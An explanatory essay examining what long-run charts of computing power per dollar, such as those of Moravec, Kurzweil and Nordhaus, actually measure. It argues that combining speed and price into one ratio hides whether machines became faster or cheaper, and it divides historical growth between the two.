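# Faster or cheaper? What drives the long-run graphs of computing power

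## What do the long-run graphs of computing power measure?

Long-run graphs of computing power show how much calculation a fixed sum of money could buy in each year, from the mechanical calculators of about 1900 to modern electronic computers. Two of them appear often in forecasts of artificial intelligence. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published one in 1998. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of technology, published the other in several versions, the best known in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. On both graphs, the line rises at least a trillionfold in about a century and bends upward. Both combine speed and price into one number, so a machine is placed higher if it is faster, cheaper, or both.

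### Moravec's chart

Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, plots 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. The horizontal axis shows the year, and the vertical axis shows MIPS (millions of instructions per second) per $1,000 of computer, so each point is a machine's speed divided by its price. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiplications, and each major division is a factor of a thousand. Steady exponential growth would make a straight line on this scale, but Moravec's points curve upward, which means the growth rate rose.

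The data table in Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) lists the speeds and prices, in 1997 dollars, of the machines on the graph. The Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976 ran at 150 MIPS and cost $24.5 million. The Apple II home computer of 1977 ran at 0.02 MIPS and cost about $3,000. The Cray was 7,500 times as fast and about 8,000 times as expensive, so the two are at almost the same height on the graph, at 0.0061 and 0.0066 MIPS per $1,000.

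The kind of machine plotted changes over time. The early rows of the table are mechanical calculators, punched-card tabulators and one-off wartime computers. By the 1990s nearly every row is a desktop computer or workstation costing a few thousand dollars, and the last supercomputer is the Cray-2 of 1985. This change is partly an accident of how the data were collected, since a 1994 computer architecture class at New York University supplied the figures for 1987 to 1994. Moravec did include machines that were poor value for money. Two machines from 1952, the Zuse-5 and the IBM CPC, differ almost two hundredfold in speed per dollar.

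The speeds are also rough. For recent machines, Moravec converted scores on standard test programs into MIPS, and he said the different tests usually agreed to within a factor of two. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that MIPS figures depend heavily on the test and on the design of the processor. He wrote that they work for similar programs on similar machines, but that it is unclear what they mean across very different ones. He still accepted them for estimates to the nearest order of magnitude (a factor of ten), and that seems right for this chart. Its vertical axis covers about thirteen orders of magnitude, so an error of one would shift a point without changing the overall pattern.

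In the caption to his chart, Moravec credits the calculators of 1900 to 1940 with a thousandfold gain in "the speed of calculation" over hand methods, although the axis shows speed per dollar. His table supports a smaller gain by either measure. The Zuse-3, the fastest machine in the table up to 1941, calculated about 170 times as fast as a person working by hand, and about 50 times as fast per dollar.

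### Kurzweil's chart

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil plotted 49 "famous" calculators and computers by their instructions per second per $1,000, in constant dollars. The series starts with the electromechanical equipment of the 1890 United States census and continues through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. Kurzweil calls these five technologies paradigms, and argues that each time one reached its limits, another replaced it. Selecting machines by fame, which Moravec did not do, probably favours those that were unusually good for their year.

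The 2005 book prints the chart twice. One version, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, covers the past. The other, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, carries the curve forward to 2100. Both use calculations per second per $1,000 on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil also fitted a formula to the twentieth-century data. With S for calculations per second per $1,000, it comes to:

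log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For each $1,000 of machine, the formula gives about one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion calculations a second in 2000. The year is in an exponent inside another exponent, which is why Kurzweil calls the growth "double" exponential. The formula's doubling time for S shrinks from about four years in 1900 to a little over two in 1950 and about fourteen months in 2000.

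The projected part of the 2001 curve counts a simpler operation than the historical part. From 2000 onward, Kurzweil assumes the kind of operation that a connection in a neural network performs, which he takes to be at least 100 times cheaper than a conventional calculation. He estimates that this difference is worth about six years of progress. Some of the projected rise therefore comes from a change in what counts as a calculation.

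Kurzweil's longer chart also marks the levels at which $1,000 of hardware is supposed to match the brain of an insect, a mouse, a human, and finally all humans together. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book of that year, sets the human mark at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and has the curve reach it around 2023. Moravec's estimate for the brain was a hundred times lower. Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, accepts the curve but asks how anyone arrives at such equivalences. The marks are a separate claim about brains, and the curve could be accurate even if every mark were in the wrong place.

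Kurzweil lists Moravec's data among his sources, so the two charts are not independent evidence. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared four long-run measurements of computing per dollar and found that two of them also rested largely on Moravec's figures.

### Speed, throughput and price

"Computing power" can refer to several quantities, and a delivery business shows how they can rank the same options differently. A $6,000 motorcycle delivers a letter across town in 20 minutes, while a $600 bicycle takes an hour. The example ignores wages and return trips. The owner could buy ten bicycles for the price of the motorcycle.

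Serial speed is how quickly a machine finishes one chain of steps in which each step needs the previous step's result. Suppose two firms negotiate by letter, each waiting for the other's reply. Six letters take two hours by motorcycle and six hours by bicycle, however many bicycles are used.

Throughput is the number of operations a machine completes per second, including those it does in parallel. The motorcycle can deliver three unrelated letters an hour, while the ten bicycles together can deliver ten.

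Price-performance is the number of calculations per second per dollar of hardware, usually adjusted for inflation. Moravec and Kurzweil plot it on their vertical axes. Per $1,000 of vehicle, the motorcycle delivers half a letter an hour and the bicycles deliver about 1.7, so a chart of this measure would put the bicycles well above the motorcycle, although the negotiating firms would still want the motorcycle.

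Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second, is one factor in serial speed. Another is how much work the processor does in each cycle. Clock speed is like the rate at which the cyclist pedals, and work per cycle is like the gear. Raising either gets the letter there sooner.

The usual unit for scientific and AI machines is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs per second on numbers with a fractional part. One such operation is a FLOP. FLOP/s and MIPS are not interchangeable. AI Impacts reports a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in which MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, while FLOP/s per dollar took 7.7 years to grow by the same factor.

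Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. A doubling time is about 0.3 times the time needed for a tenfold rise, so Sandberg and Bostrom's two figures come to roughly 20 months and 28 months. Over fifty years, the choice of unit alone would change the total growth by a factor of more than 200.

The quantities diverge in the same way for real machines. *Fast (past) evolution* compares a supercomputer that the Belgian university KU Leuven ran in 1994 with a thin laptop from 2014. The last column and last row of the table are calculated from its figures, without adjusting for inflation.

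| | 1994 supercomputer | 2014 laptop | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 16 | 1 (two cores) | |
| Clock speed | 66 MHz | 1.3 GHz | 20 times higher |
| Throughput | 4.25 billion FLOP/s | 41.6 billion FLOP/s | 10 times higher |
| Price | about €1 million | €1,300 | about 770 times lower |
| FLOP/s per euro | about 4,250 | about 32 million | about 7,500 times higher |

A price-performance graph would show only the bottom row. Most of the rise in this pair comes from the fall in price, but a supercomputer and a laptop are different kinds of product, and another pair would divide the rise differently between price and performance.

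High throughput also doesn't always produce useful speed. In the 1998 exchange, Moravec described a 1992 sabbatical at the company Thinking Machines, where he tried about six ways of fitting a robot-mapping program onto a computer with 4,096 small processors. The processors had to keep exchanging data, and the delays held the program to about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS on the ordinary workstation on his desk.

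Moore's law is Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval. He made it in 1965 and revised the interval to about two years in 1975. The law describes the number of transistors rather than speed or price, although shrinking transistors helped improve both for decades.

People still often call the price-performance curve Moore's law. In *Turing's Prophecy*, Kurzweil describes the law as a doubling of "computing speeds and densities" every 18 months and says that it has held for more than a hundred years. Integrated circuits date only from about 1958, so a law about chips can't be that old. Kurzweil's 2001 essay is more careful and applies Moore's law only to the latest of the five technologies on the chart.

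### Faster, cheaper, or economic

One of three rival readings of the curve is that machines became faster. Kurzweil's vocabulary suggests this reading. The 2005 appendix calls calculations per second per unit cost "Velocity", and *Turing's Prophecy* promises a computer twice as fast for the same money. Moravec also gives a physical reason for the speedup, pointing out that smaller components have less inertia and switch faster, using less energy.

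A rival reading is that computing became cheaper. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil also described the trend this way, as a trillionfold increase in the computation that a dollar buys. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that his first chart of this kind, made in 1974, plotted the price of a transistor rather than speed. That price had fallen from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970.

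Others hold that the curve mostly reflects economics. This is a claim about causes, and it is compatible with machines having become faster, cheaper or both. On this view the growth came from larger markets, harder competition and more money for research and factories, and it would slow if those did. Moravec supplies some of the material. He writes that once microcomputers reached consumers in the 1980s, the time needed to bring out a new generation of machines fell from two years to under nine months. Kurzweil's equations supply more. In their simplest form, where better computers help people to design better computers, growth is exponential and the graph is a straight line. The upward bend appears when he adds spending on computation that itself grows exponentially. (The appendix also derives a bend from a network effect, with no spending term, so the equations alone cannot decide the matter.)

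Speed and price can be separated in the historical record. Kenneth Knight's data on computers from 1944 to 1967 list operations per second in one column and the seconds of machine time that could be rented for a dollar in another, according to The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016). Kurzweil's 2005 book also includes a chart of *Processor Performance (MIPS)* without prices, three pages before his famous chart.

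Anyone who forecasts AI from the curve has to choose a reading of it, knowingly or not. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each working a thousand times faster than a human, so that a year would be like a millennium to them. Cheap throughput could supply the thousand scientists, but making each one a thousand times faster takes serial speed, which a rise in calculations per second per dollar does not guarantee. If the economic reading is right, extending the line to 2040 is partly a bet that buyers will keep paying for the next generation of hardware.

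Moravec's forecast, by contrast, was about price. He judged that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the human brain in computing power, but that nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when their hardware cost about $1,000, which he expected to happen in the 2020s.

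Even a forecast about price has to include the budget. Moravec estimates that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the computers that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. They stayed at that speed, he explains in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, because spending on each machine fell as fast as computing got cheaper. AI researchers had $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million ones in the 1970s, and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s.

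## What is lost when speed and price are combined in one number?

A chart of calculations per second per dollar records how speed moved relative to price, and it loses the movement of each on its own. If S is a machine's operations per second and P is its price, the height of a point on the chart is

R = S / P

and the growth rates follow by subtraction:

growth of R = growth of S − growth of P

The subtraction is exact for logarithmic growth rates. With yearly multiples, the equivalent step is to divide. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that between 2019 and early 2025 the leading AI supercomputers gained performance by a factor of 2.5 a year while their hardware cost rose by a factor of 1.9 a year. Performance per dollar therefore grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year. (Subtracting ordinary percentages, 150 minus 90, would wrongly give 60 percent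 growth instead of about 32.)

R alone does not determine S or P. Multiplying a curve for R by any invented history of prices gives a history of speeds that fits the curve. The same curve is therefore compatible with infinitely many histories of speed and price, including some in which machines became much more expensive.

Speed per dollar can grow at nearly the same rate in two periods even if speed and price change very differently. During the stall in AI computing that Moravec described in *Power and Presence* (1998), from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, the price of a researcher's machine fell a thousandfold while its speed stayed the same. Over roughly 23 years, that fall raised speed per dollar by a factor of about 1.35 a year, very near the rate for AI supercomputers since 2019. But the recent supercomputers have become far faster, and their price has nearly doubled each year.

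In *AI's Sudden Boil*, Moravec adds that the price of a research machine stopped falling in 1990, after which its power doubled yearly and reached 1,000 MIPS by 2000. A chart of speed per dollar shows a rising line in both periods. Computer chess was the visible exception to the earlier stall, because large computer companies gave chess researchers access to their most powerful machines. Chess programmers were on the same price-performance curve as everyone else in AI, but they used much more expensive computers.

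### Three worlds with the same ratio

Suppose a machine that performs a billion operations a second costs $100,000, and R then rises a thousandfold. The table gives three ways this could happen. Each machine in this example works through one step at a time, so its speed is serial speed.

| | Starting point | Faster world | Cheaper world | Faster and dearer world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, one machine | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 10 trillion |
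| Price of one machine | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100 | $1 million |
| Operations per second per dollar | 10,000 | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Total operations per second for $1 million | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Time for a chain of 10¹⁵ dependent steps | 11.6 days | 17 minutes | 11.6 days | 100 seconds |

In the cheaper world, a person with $100 can own a computer, and a school district with $100,000 can put one on each of a thousand desks. Neither is possible in the other two worlds, where $100 doesn't buy a computer. But nobody in the cheaper world, however rich, can finish the long chain in less than 11.6 days.

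A small firm with $100,000 is best off in the faster world because it can buy a machine that finishes the chain in 17 minutes. No machine in the cheaper world is that fast, and those in the faster and more expensive world are beyond the firm's budget. A buyer with $1 million who needs the answer within two minutes can get it only in the faster and more expensive world. In the faster world, the same money buys ten machines, but each still takes 17 minutes.

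If anyone could rent a fast machine by the second at no extra cost, the faster and more expensive world would be the best of the three for almost every purpose, except those that need computers physically present in many places. A very fast machine can do the work of many slow ones by taking their jobs in turn, and it can also speed up a single chain of dependent steps, which many slow machines cannot do.

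### "$1,000 of computer"

Moravec labels the quantity on his chart "the number of MIPS in $1,000 of computer". The phrase makes sense for a desktop machine. But he put the price of the Cray-1 at $24.5 million in 1997 dollars, so $1,000 corresponded to 1/24,500 of a Cray, a fraction that nobody sold. Moravec and Kurzweil both assume in their charts that a buyer can get a small piece of a large machine or combine small machines to get a large amount of computing.

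Renting let some customers pay for only a small part of a large machine's computing. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes a 1953 paper by the computing pioneer Herbert Grosch, in which a large machine performs a million multiplications an hour for $400. At that rate, a customer could in principle rent nine seconds of machine time for a dollar, enough for 2,500 multiplications, but would not own the machine.

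A chart-maker can also add small machines together. AI Impacts examined a Wikipedia table of the price of one billion FLOP/s. For years when no single computer was that fast, the table's compilers added up the cost of enough slower ones to reach the total. Once single machines could do it, they listed the cheapest. The early prices are therefore for collections of computers that nobody may ever have assembled. They also assume that the work could be split across the collection, which is true of only some work. AI Impacts called the table dubious, partly because its 2015 price was less than a tenth of any that AI Impacts could find.

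Even where computing is divisible, its price may not be proportional to its power. *Computer History*, a web page on the speeds of past machines, gives a formula in which a machine's FLOP/s equals its price in dollars multiplied by 1.53 once for each year since 1973. The page calls this treatment of price "deceiving", since twice the money does not usually buy twice the power. One reason is that expensive machines sell in smaller numbers, so each buyer carries more of the development cost.

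In the 1950s, large machines gave more speed for their price than small ones. Grosch proposed that doing a calculation ten times as cheaply meant doing it a hundred times as fast. Under that rule, speed rises with the square of price, so a machine that costs ten times as much has an R ten times higher. The height of a point on the graph then depends on the machine's size as well as its year.

Kenneth Knight tested Grosch's law on computers from 1950 to 1961 and found that speed rose as price to the power 2.18 for commercial work and 1.92 for scientific work. When The Shape of Code refitted his data, the commercial exponent was similar, at 2.38, but the scientific one was 3.56, a difference it could not explain. It also found that fits to individual years do not come close to Grosch's law. More expensive computers do seem to have delivered more speed for the money in that period, but how much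 more is uncertain.

By the early 2000s the advantage had reversed. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) compares an IBM supercomputer, listed at $50 million in 2002, with a Dell personal computer from 2004. The supercomputer cost about 34 times as much for the same performance. But the Dell was two years newer, and Nordhaus estimates that the cost of computing was falling by almost half each year at the time, so the ratio for machines from the same year was probably nearer ten.

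### Dollars across a century

Comparing computing power per dollar across years requires adjusting for changes in what a dollar is worth. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated that between 1850 and 2006 computing became 7.1 trillion times cheaper relative to prices in general, and 73 trillion times cheaper relative to wages. Both estimates cover the same machines, so the tenfold difference comes from the rise in what an hour of work could buy. Which figure is more useful depends on the question. A firm deciding whether to replace clerks with machines, for example, would compare computing with wages.

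What the buyer gets for the money also changes. In late 2005 an Intel processor sold for $218, and the Dell computer that contained it sold for $809. The rest paid for the disk, case, software and other extras. Dividing the processor's speed by the price of the whole computer gives a ratio about a quarter as high as dividing by the processor's own price. Nordhaus worked through a case in which computation accounted for all of a 1965 minicomputer's price but only a quarter of a 2005 computer's. Leaving out the extras raised the rate of price decline over those forty years only slightly, from 45 to 48 percent a year.

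Recent charts often cover only the chip. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) covers graphics processing units (GPUs), the parallel chips that run most AI. It divides each chip's theoretical peak speed by its inflation-adjusted purchase price and leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. A chip that is cheap to buy but expensive to run therefore looks like better value than it is.

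A chip's performance per dollar can rise even when its speed stays the same. In Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the rating of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, rises by 25 percent between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumed that the H100's price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, which alone would raise the rating by about 15 percent. The adjustment for inflation accounts for the rest.

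Sellers' margins also affect the ratio. Epoch uses sale prices for Nvidia's chips, but for the chips Google designs for itself, it uses production costs plus the manufacturing partners' margin. Epoch acknowledges that this makes Google's chips appear cheaper than they would probably be for an outside buyer.

### Which machines are on the chart

Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Nvidia's newer GB300 bought 2.33 times as much performance as one spent on an H100, and a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.88 times as much. A chart with one point for that quarter could put it almost anywhere in a sixfold range.

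The slope also depends on whether a graph plots the best-value chip of each quarter or the average purchase. From the third quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e remained the best-value chip in Epoch's data, and its performance per dollar barely changed. Over the same period, the performance bought by the average dollar more than doubled because buyers moved from the H100 generation to the next one.

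An earlier dataset, from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, has the same problem over a longer period. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It doubled every 2.07 years for the 26 models that machine-learning researchers commonly used, and every 2.95 years for the best-value GPU of each month. Over fifteen years, those rates multiply price-performance by about 70, 150 and 34 respectively.

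The trend for machine-learning chips is very uncertain and does not differ significantly from the trend for all GPUs. Epoch also notes that laboratories may have spent more over time to get better chips, in which case part of the apparently faster hardware trend would be a change in buying habits. The slower rate for the best-value chips does differ significantly from the overall trend.

If large machines were better value than small ones in the 1950s and worse value by the early 2000s, charting only the largest, fastest machine of each year would understate the growth in computing power per dollar for ordinary computers. The chart would start above one of ordinary computers and finish below it.

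Some papers plot only records. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* keeps a data point only if no earlier one beats it, a method taken from a 2006 study by Koh and Magee. The paper does this because, with incomplete data, it is easier to keep track of the best technology than of every technology. But a series of records can only improve or stay flat, so it can never show technology getting worse. After floods in Thailand destroyed hard-drive factories in October 2011, the price of storage rose for a while, and a records-only chart would show that rise as a level stretch.

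steve.blog's *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), an extension of Kurzweil's chart by the investor Steve Jurvetson, also follows the frontier. Jurvetson says so openly, mentioning "thousands of invisible dots below the line", among them everything Intel had made in the previous 15 years. The final dot is a prediction for 2026. A reader of this chart learns what the best available purchase was in each year, and very little about the computers that most people owned.

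### The case for the ratio

Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber defend the combined measure in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a 2014 article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They call Kurzweil's emphasis on computations per dollar "perfectly reasonable", because most people don't care how a processor works but do care how much they can get done for their money. They also cite Fuller and Millett, who wrote in 2011 that scaling up computing performance implicitly means increasing performance per dollar.

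This defence is right for a buyer with a large budget and work that splits easily. Total throughput equals the budget multiplied by R, so S and P don't matter separately. That is why $1 million buys the same 10 trillion operations a second in all three imaginary worlds.

Another advantage of the ratio is that it does not depend on what counts as one machine. Pilz and colleagues list Colossus, a system built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips, 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and a hardware cost of about $7 billion. The same system can be described as 200,000 machines that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and cost $35,000. Speed and price per machine differ between the two descriptions by a factor of 200,000, while FLOP/s per dollar is identical. Separating speed from price therefore requires deciding what counts as one machine, and for a modern data centre there is no obvious answer.

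AI developers are often in the position of the large buyer. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post that extends Kurzweil's curve, drew objections based on the physical limits of chips. Its author replied that price-performance matters more for forecasting than raw chip speed. Training and running large models benefit from massive parallelism, the author argued, and buyers can scale up by adding chips.

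The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, applies similar reasoning to export controls. It argues that where chips can be networked in similar ways, performance per chip has limited strategic relevance and performance per dollar matters most. By that measure, IFP judges Nvidia's advanced Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, to be highly competitive with the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch, however, estimates that the H100 provides less than half as much performance per dollar as Blackwell's GB300. The two groups may be calculating the ratio from different prices, since Epoch counts only the chip and not the server around it.

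Muehlhauser and Rieber also believed that computations per dollar had kept growing exponentially up to 2014, although clock speeds had fallen off their own exponential trend a decade earlier. AI Impacts thought the same data showed that growth had dropped sharply in the last few years. So the defence of the measure is stronger than Muehlhauser and Rieber's evidence for its continued growth.

The remaining objection concerns how people use the number. Ilkka Tuomi, a critic of Kurzweil's claims about exponential growth, complains in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that others stretched an observation about the cheapest way to manufacture chips into claims about processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. Calculations per second per dollar is easy to stretch in the same way, because its first three words sound like a measure of speed. It is a good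 guide to how much work a budget will buy when the work can be split up, but it doesn't show whether a buyer can afford the smallest useful machine, or how soon a job that can't be split will finish.

### Plots that keep speed and price apart

The simplest remedy is to draw two graphs, one of speed and one of price. Nordhaus graphs speed since 1850 separately, but his second graph shows the cost per unit of computing power, which is the inverse of the combined ratio, instead of price alone. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports separate growth rates for computing performance, memory, release price and power consumption, along with the ratios per dollar and per watt. It does this for both the top chips of each year and Nvidia's whole data-centre range. Price grew almost twice as fast among the top chips as across the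 whole range.

In their headline figures, throughput for operations on 16-bit numbers doubles every 1.43 years and release prices double about every five years. Together, these imply that throughput per dollar doubles roughly every two years, but a reader given only the two-year figure could not work out the other two.

Another remedy is to plot speed against cost for all the machines of a given year and draw a line through them. Knight's data suit this well because they list speed and seconds of machine time per dollar in separate columns. The second column is the inverse of the cost of machine time, so nine seconds per dollar is $400 an hour.

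If each year has its own line, the line moves along the cost axis when existing machines become cheaper and extends further along the speed axis when faster machines appear. The three imaginary worlds, which share one height on a price-performance chart, become three widely separated points. The Shape of Code's version of the plot shows that between 1953 and 1961 a dollar bought about 15 percent more machine time each year at any given speed. However, Knight's model assumes the same rate of improvement every year, so the lines cannot show a sudden jump.

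SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, with cost data from July 2026, is a present-day comparison similar to this plot. It lists what operators spend on different chips to produce a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) at a set speed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, the cost on Nvidia's systems ranges from $1.41 to $5.92 in one standard test, while the entry for AMD's MI355X reads "cannot reach". In a harder test, which imitates an AI agent working through a long task, none of the four systems with results reaches the set speed. The chips in those systems all have a valid figure for operations per second per dollar, but they cannot produce tokens at that speed at any price.

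## Did computers get faster or cheaper between 1850 and 2006?

Computers got both faster and cheaper. From the 1940s to the 1970s, nearly all the growth in computing per dollar came from faster machines. From the 1970s to the early 2000s, roughly three-fifths came from faster machines and two-fifths from cheaper machine time. These shares are calculated from the data in Nordhaus's 2007 study of 253 devices and methods, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus published speed and cost side by side but did not divide the growth between them.

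### From pencil and paper to test programs

Nordhaus measures performance in computations per second, scaled so that one unit is the computing power of a person who adds two five-digit numbers by hand in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. The VAX-11/780, a late-1970s minicomputer that engineers later used as a standard of comparison, has about 150 million units.

No single test works across that range, so he links several. Until the Second World War, nearly all commercial machines could only add, and he compares them by how long an addition took. For computers from the mid-1940s to the 1970s, he relies mainly on two formulas, one from Kenneth Knight and one from Hans Moravec. Both combine the time needed for arithmetic with the size of the memory and the length of the numbers a machine could handle. For later machines, he uses benchmarks, standard sets of test programs. The last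 of them, SPEC2000, includes programs that play chess, compress files and simulate a crash.

Errors could build up along such a chain, so Nordhaus tested it from end to end. His colleague Ray Fair timed a 1.7 GHz Dell, which took 315 seconds to do a trillion additions and 60 seconds to do 100 billion multiplications. By Moravec's formula, those times make the Dell 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation, close to the chained index's figure of 410 billion. The check covered only arithmetic, and other work may have sped up less. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar grew at a logarithmic rate of 62 percent a year on Nordhaus's index and 52 percent on WorldBench, a test based on everyday PC programs. Over ten years, that gap compounds to a factor of about 2.7.

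The data from before 1945 are much weaker. Nordhaus considers the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three. The operator's skill also mattered. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator needed 120. That result would make an abacus used by a champion about four and a half times as powerful as hand calculation, but the advantage was only about 10 percent for users with the lowest Japanese abacus licence.

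### The cost of an hour

A computer lasts for years, so its price has to be spread over the work it does. Nordhaus counts 10 percent of a machine's price a year for interest and another 10 percent for depreciation, assumes 2,000 hours of use a year, and adds running costs. The result is the machine-hour cost, the cost of owning and running one machine for one hour. Each hour, interest and depreciation together come to a ten-thousandth of the machine's price, which is $100 for a $1 million mainframe and 20 cents for a $2,000 PC.

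These rates are rough. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), an early draft of the study, put depreciation at 30 percent. A revised draft with the same title (Nordhaus 2002) put it at 20 percent, although its figures for individual machines are consistent only with 10 percent. Both drafts justify the approximation with a remark adapted from the economist Robert Gordon, that in this area "economics is a one-digit science". The assumption of 2,000 hours for every machine matters more to the question of faster or cheaper than the depreciation rate, which hardly matters because a different rate would change the capital cost of early and late machines by the same factor.

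### A slow century and a sudden break

Between 1850 and 2006, calculations per dollar rose 7 trillion-fold and performance rose about 2 trillion-fold. The ratio of these figures implies that an hour of computing in 2006 cost about three and a half times less than an hour of a clerk's time in 1850, after inflation. Speed therefore accounts for almost all of the growth in calculations per dollar when only those two dates are compared. In the decades between them, however, an hour on a computer cost far more than an hour of anyone's labour.

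Nordhaus finds that the cost of computing fell by only about 0.6 percent a year before 1945, a decline statistically indistinguishable from zero. The typical machine of 1900 to 1939 was 18 times as fast as hand calculation but cost more per hour, so a calculation cost about a fifth as much as it did by hand.

The break in the trend most likely came in 1944, although the years on either side also fit the data. The cost of a computation fell by about 36 percent a year from 1945 to 1955. The decline slowed to 19 percent a year between 1975 and 1985, then reached 52 percent a year in the following decade. These are ordinary percentages, converted from the study's logarithmic rates. Costs had been falling rapidly for two decades when Gordon Moore made his observation about chips in 1965.

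### Dividing the growth

For each period, Nordhaus gives the median performance of the machines and the median cost of a million computations. Multiplying the two gives the cost of running a machine for an hour. The median machine of the 1940s performed 1,670 computations a second, or about 6 million an hour. At $25.70 per million, an hour cost about $155. The last column of the table shows this hourly cost for every period, in 2006 dollars.

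| Period | Performance (hand calculation = 1) | Cost per million computations | Machine-hour cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation | 1 | $458 | $1.65 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | $146 | $3.41 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | $92 | $5.87 |
| 1940s | 1,670 | $25.70 | $155 |
| 1950s | 118,000 | $0.76 (corrected) | $325 |
| 1960s | 2.9 million | $0.034 | $355 |
| 1970s | 75 million | $0.00059 | $159 |
| 1980s | 150 million | $0.000047 | $26 |
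| 1990s | 40 billion | $2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | $3.01 |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | $1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $0.41 |

The study lists the 1950s cost as $76.40, which appears to be a misprint by a factor of 100. At that price, computing would have become three times as expensive after the 1940s, and an hour on a typical machine would have cost more than $32,000. Nordhaus's growth rates for the same data fit a cost of 76 cents.

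Between the 1940s and the 1970s, performance rose about 45,000-fold, while the cost of a machine-hour was almost the same at the end ($159) as at the start ($155). Speed therefore accounts for all the growth in computing per dollar over that period. Machine time was more than twice as expensive in the middle of the period as at either end. A buyer in the 1960s paid more per hour than one in the 1940s but got about 1,700 times as much computing for it.

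After the 1970s, computers got both faster and cheaper. By 2000–2006, performance had risen about 11,000-fold and machine-hours had become about 385 times cheaper. Because these gains multiply, the fairest way to compare them is to count doublings. Performance doubled about 13.5 times, and the cost of a machine-hour halved about 8.6 times. Of these 22 doublings and halvings, 61 percent came from performance and 39 percent from cheaper machine time.

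| Interval | Performance gain | Fall in machine-hour cost | Gain in computations per dollar | Share from performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s to 1970s | 45,000 times | none (3% rise) | 43,000 times | just over 100% |
| 1970s to 1980s | 2 times | 6.2 times | 12.5 times | 28% |
| 1980s to 1990s | 268 times | 8.5 times | 2,270 times | 72% |
| 1990s to 2000–2006 | 21 times | 7.3 times | 152 times | 60% |
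| 1970s to 2000–2006 | 11,000 times | 385 times | 4.3 million times | 61% |

### Mainframes give way to personal computers

The step from the 1970s to the 1980s is the only one in which lower cost contributed more than higher speed. The median machine became only twice as fast, and its memory halved. This happened because small, cheap computers had come onto the market and make up much of the 1980s sample, not because computer engineering had stalled.

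The earlier drafts show the same change more starkly. In Nordhaus's 2001 figures, representative machines of 1970 and 1980 are equally fast, but the price falls from $675,000 to $18,600. AI Impacts warns in its *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* that the data behind that draft seem to differ from other sources by orders of magnitude, so they would be weak evidence alone. But the 2002 draft, for which Nordhaus and an assistant went back to original sources, also shows the price falling over that decade, from $788,000 to $40,900, while performance falls by almost two-thirds.

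Individual machines show more clearly what became cheaper. The 2002 draft lists each machine's price, performance and running cost, and the hourly costs below follow from those figures. Prices are in 1996 dollars, and performance is in millions of standard operations per second.

| Machine | Price | Performance | Clock speed | Machine-hour cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | $3.3 million | 0.0015 | 100 kHz | $346 |
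| IBM 370/168-3, 1975 | $7.9 million | 38.9 | 12.5 MHz | $882 |
| IBM PC, 1981 | $5,610 | 0.2 | 4.77 MHz | $0.71 |
| Dell Dimension 4300S, 2002 | $998 | 2,760 | 1.7 GHz | $0.27 |

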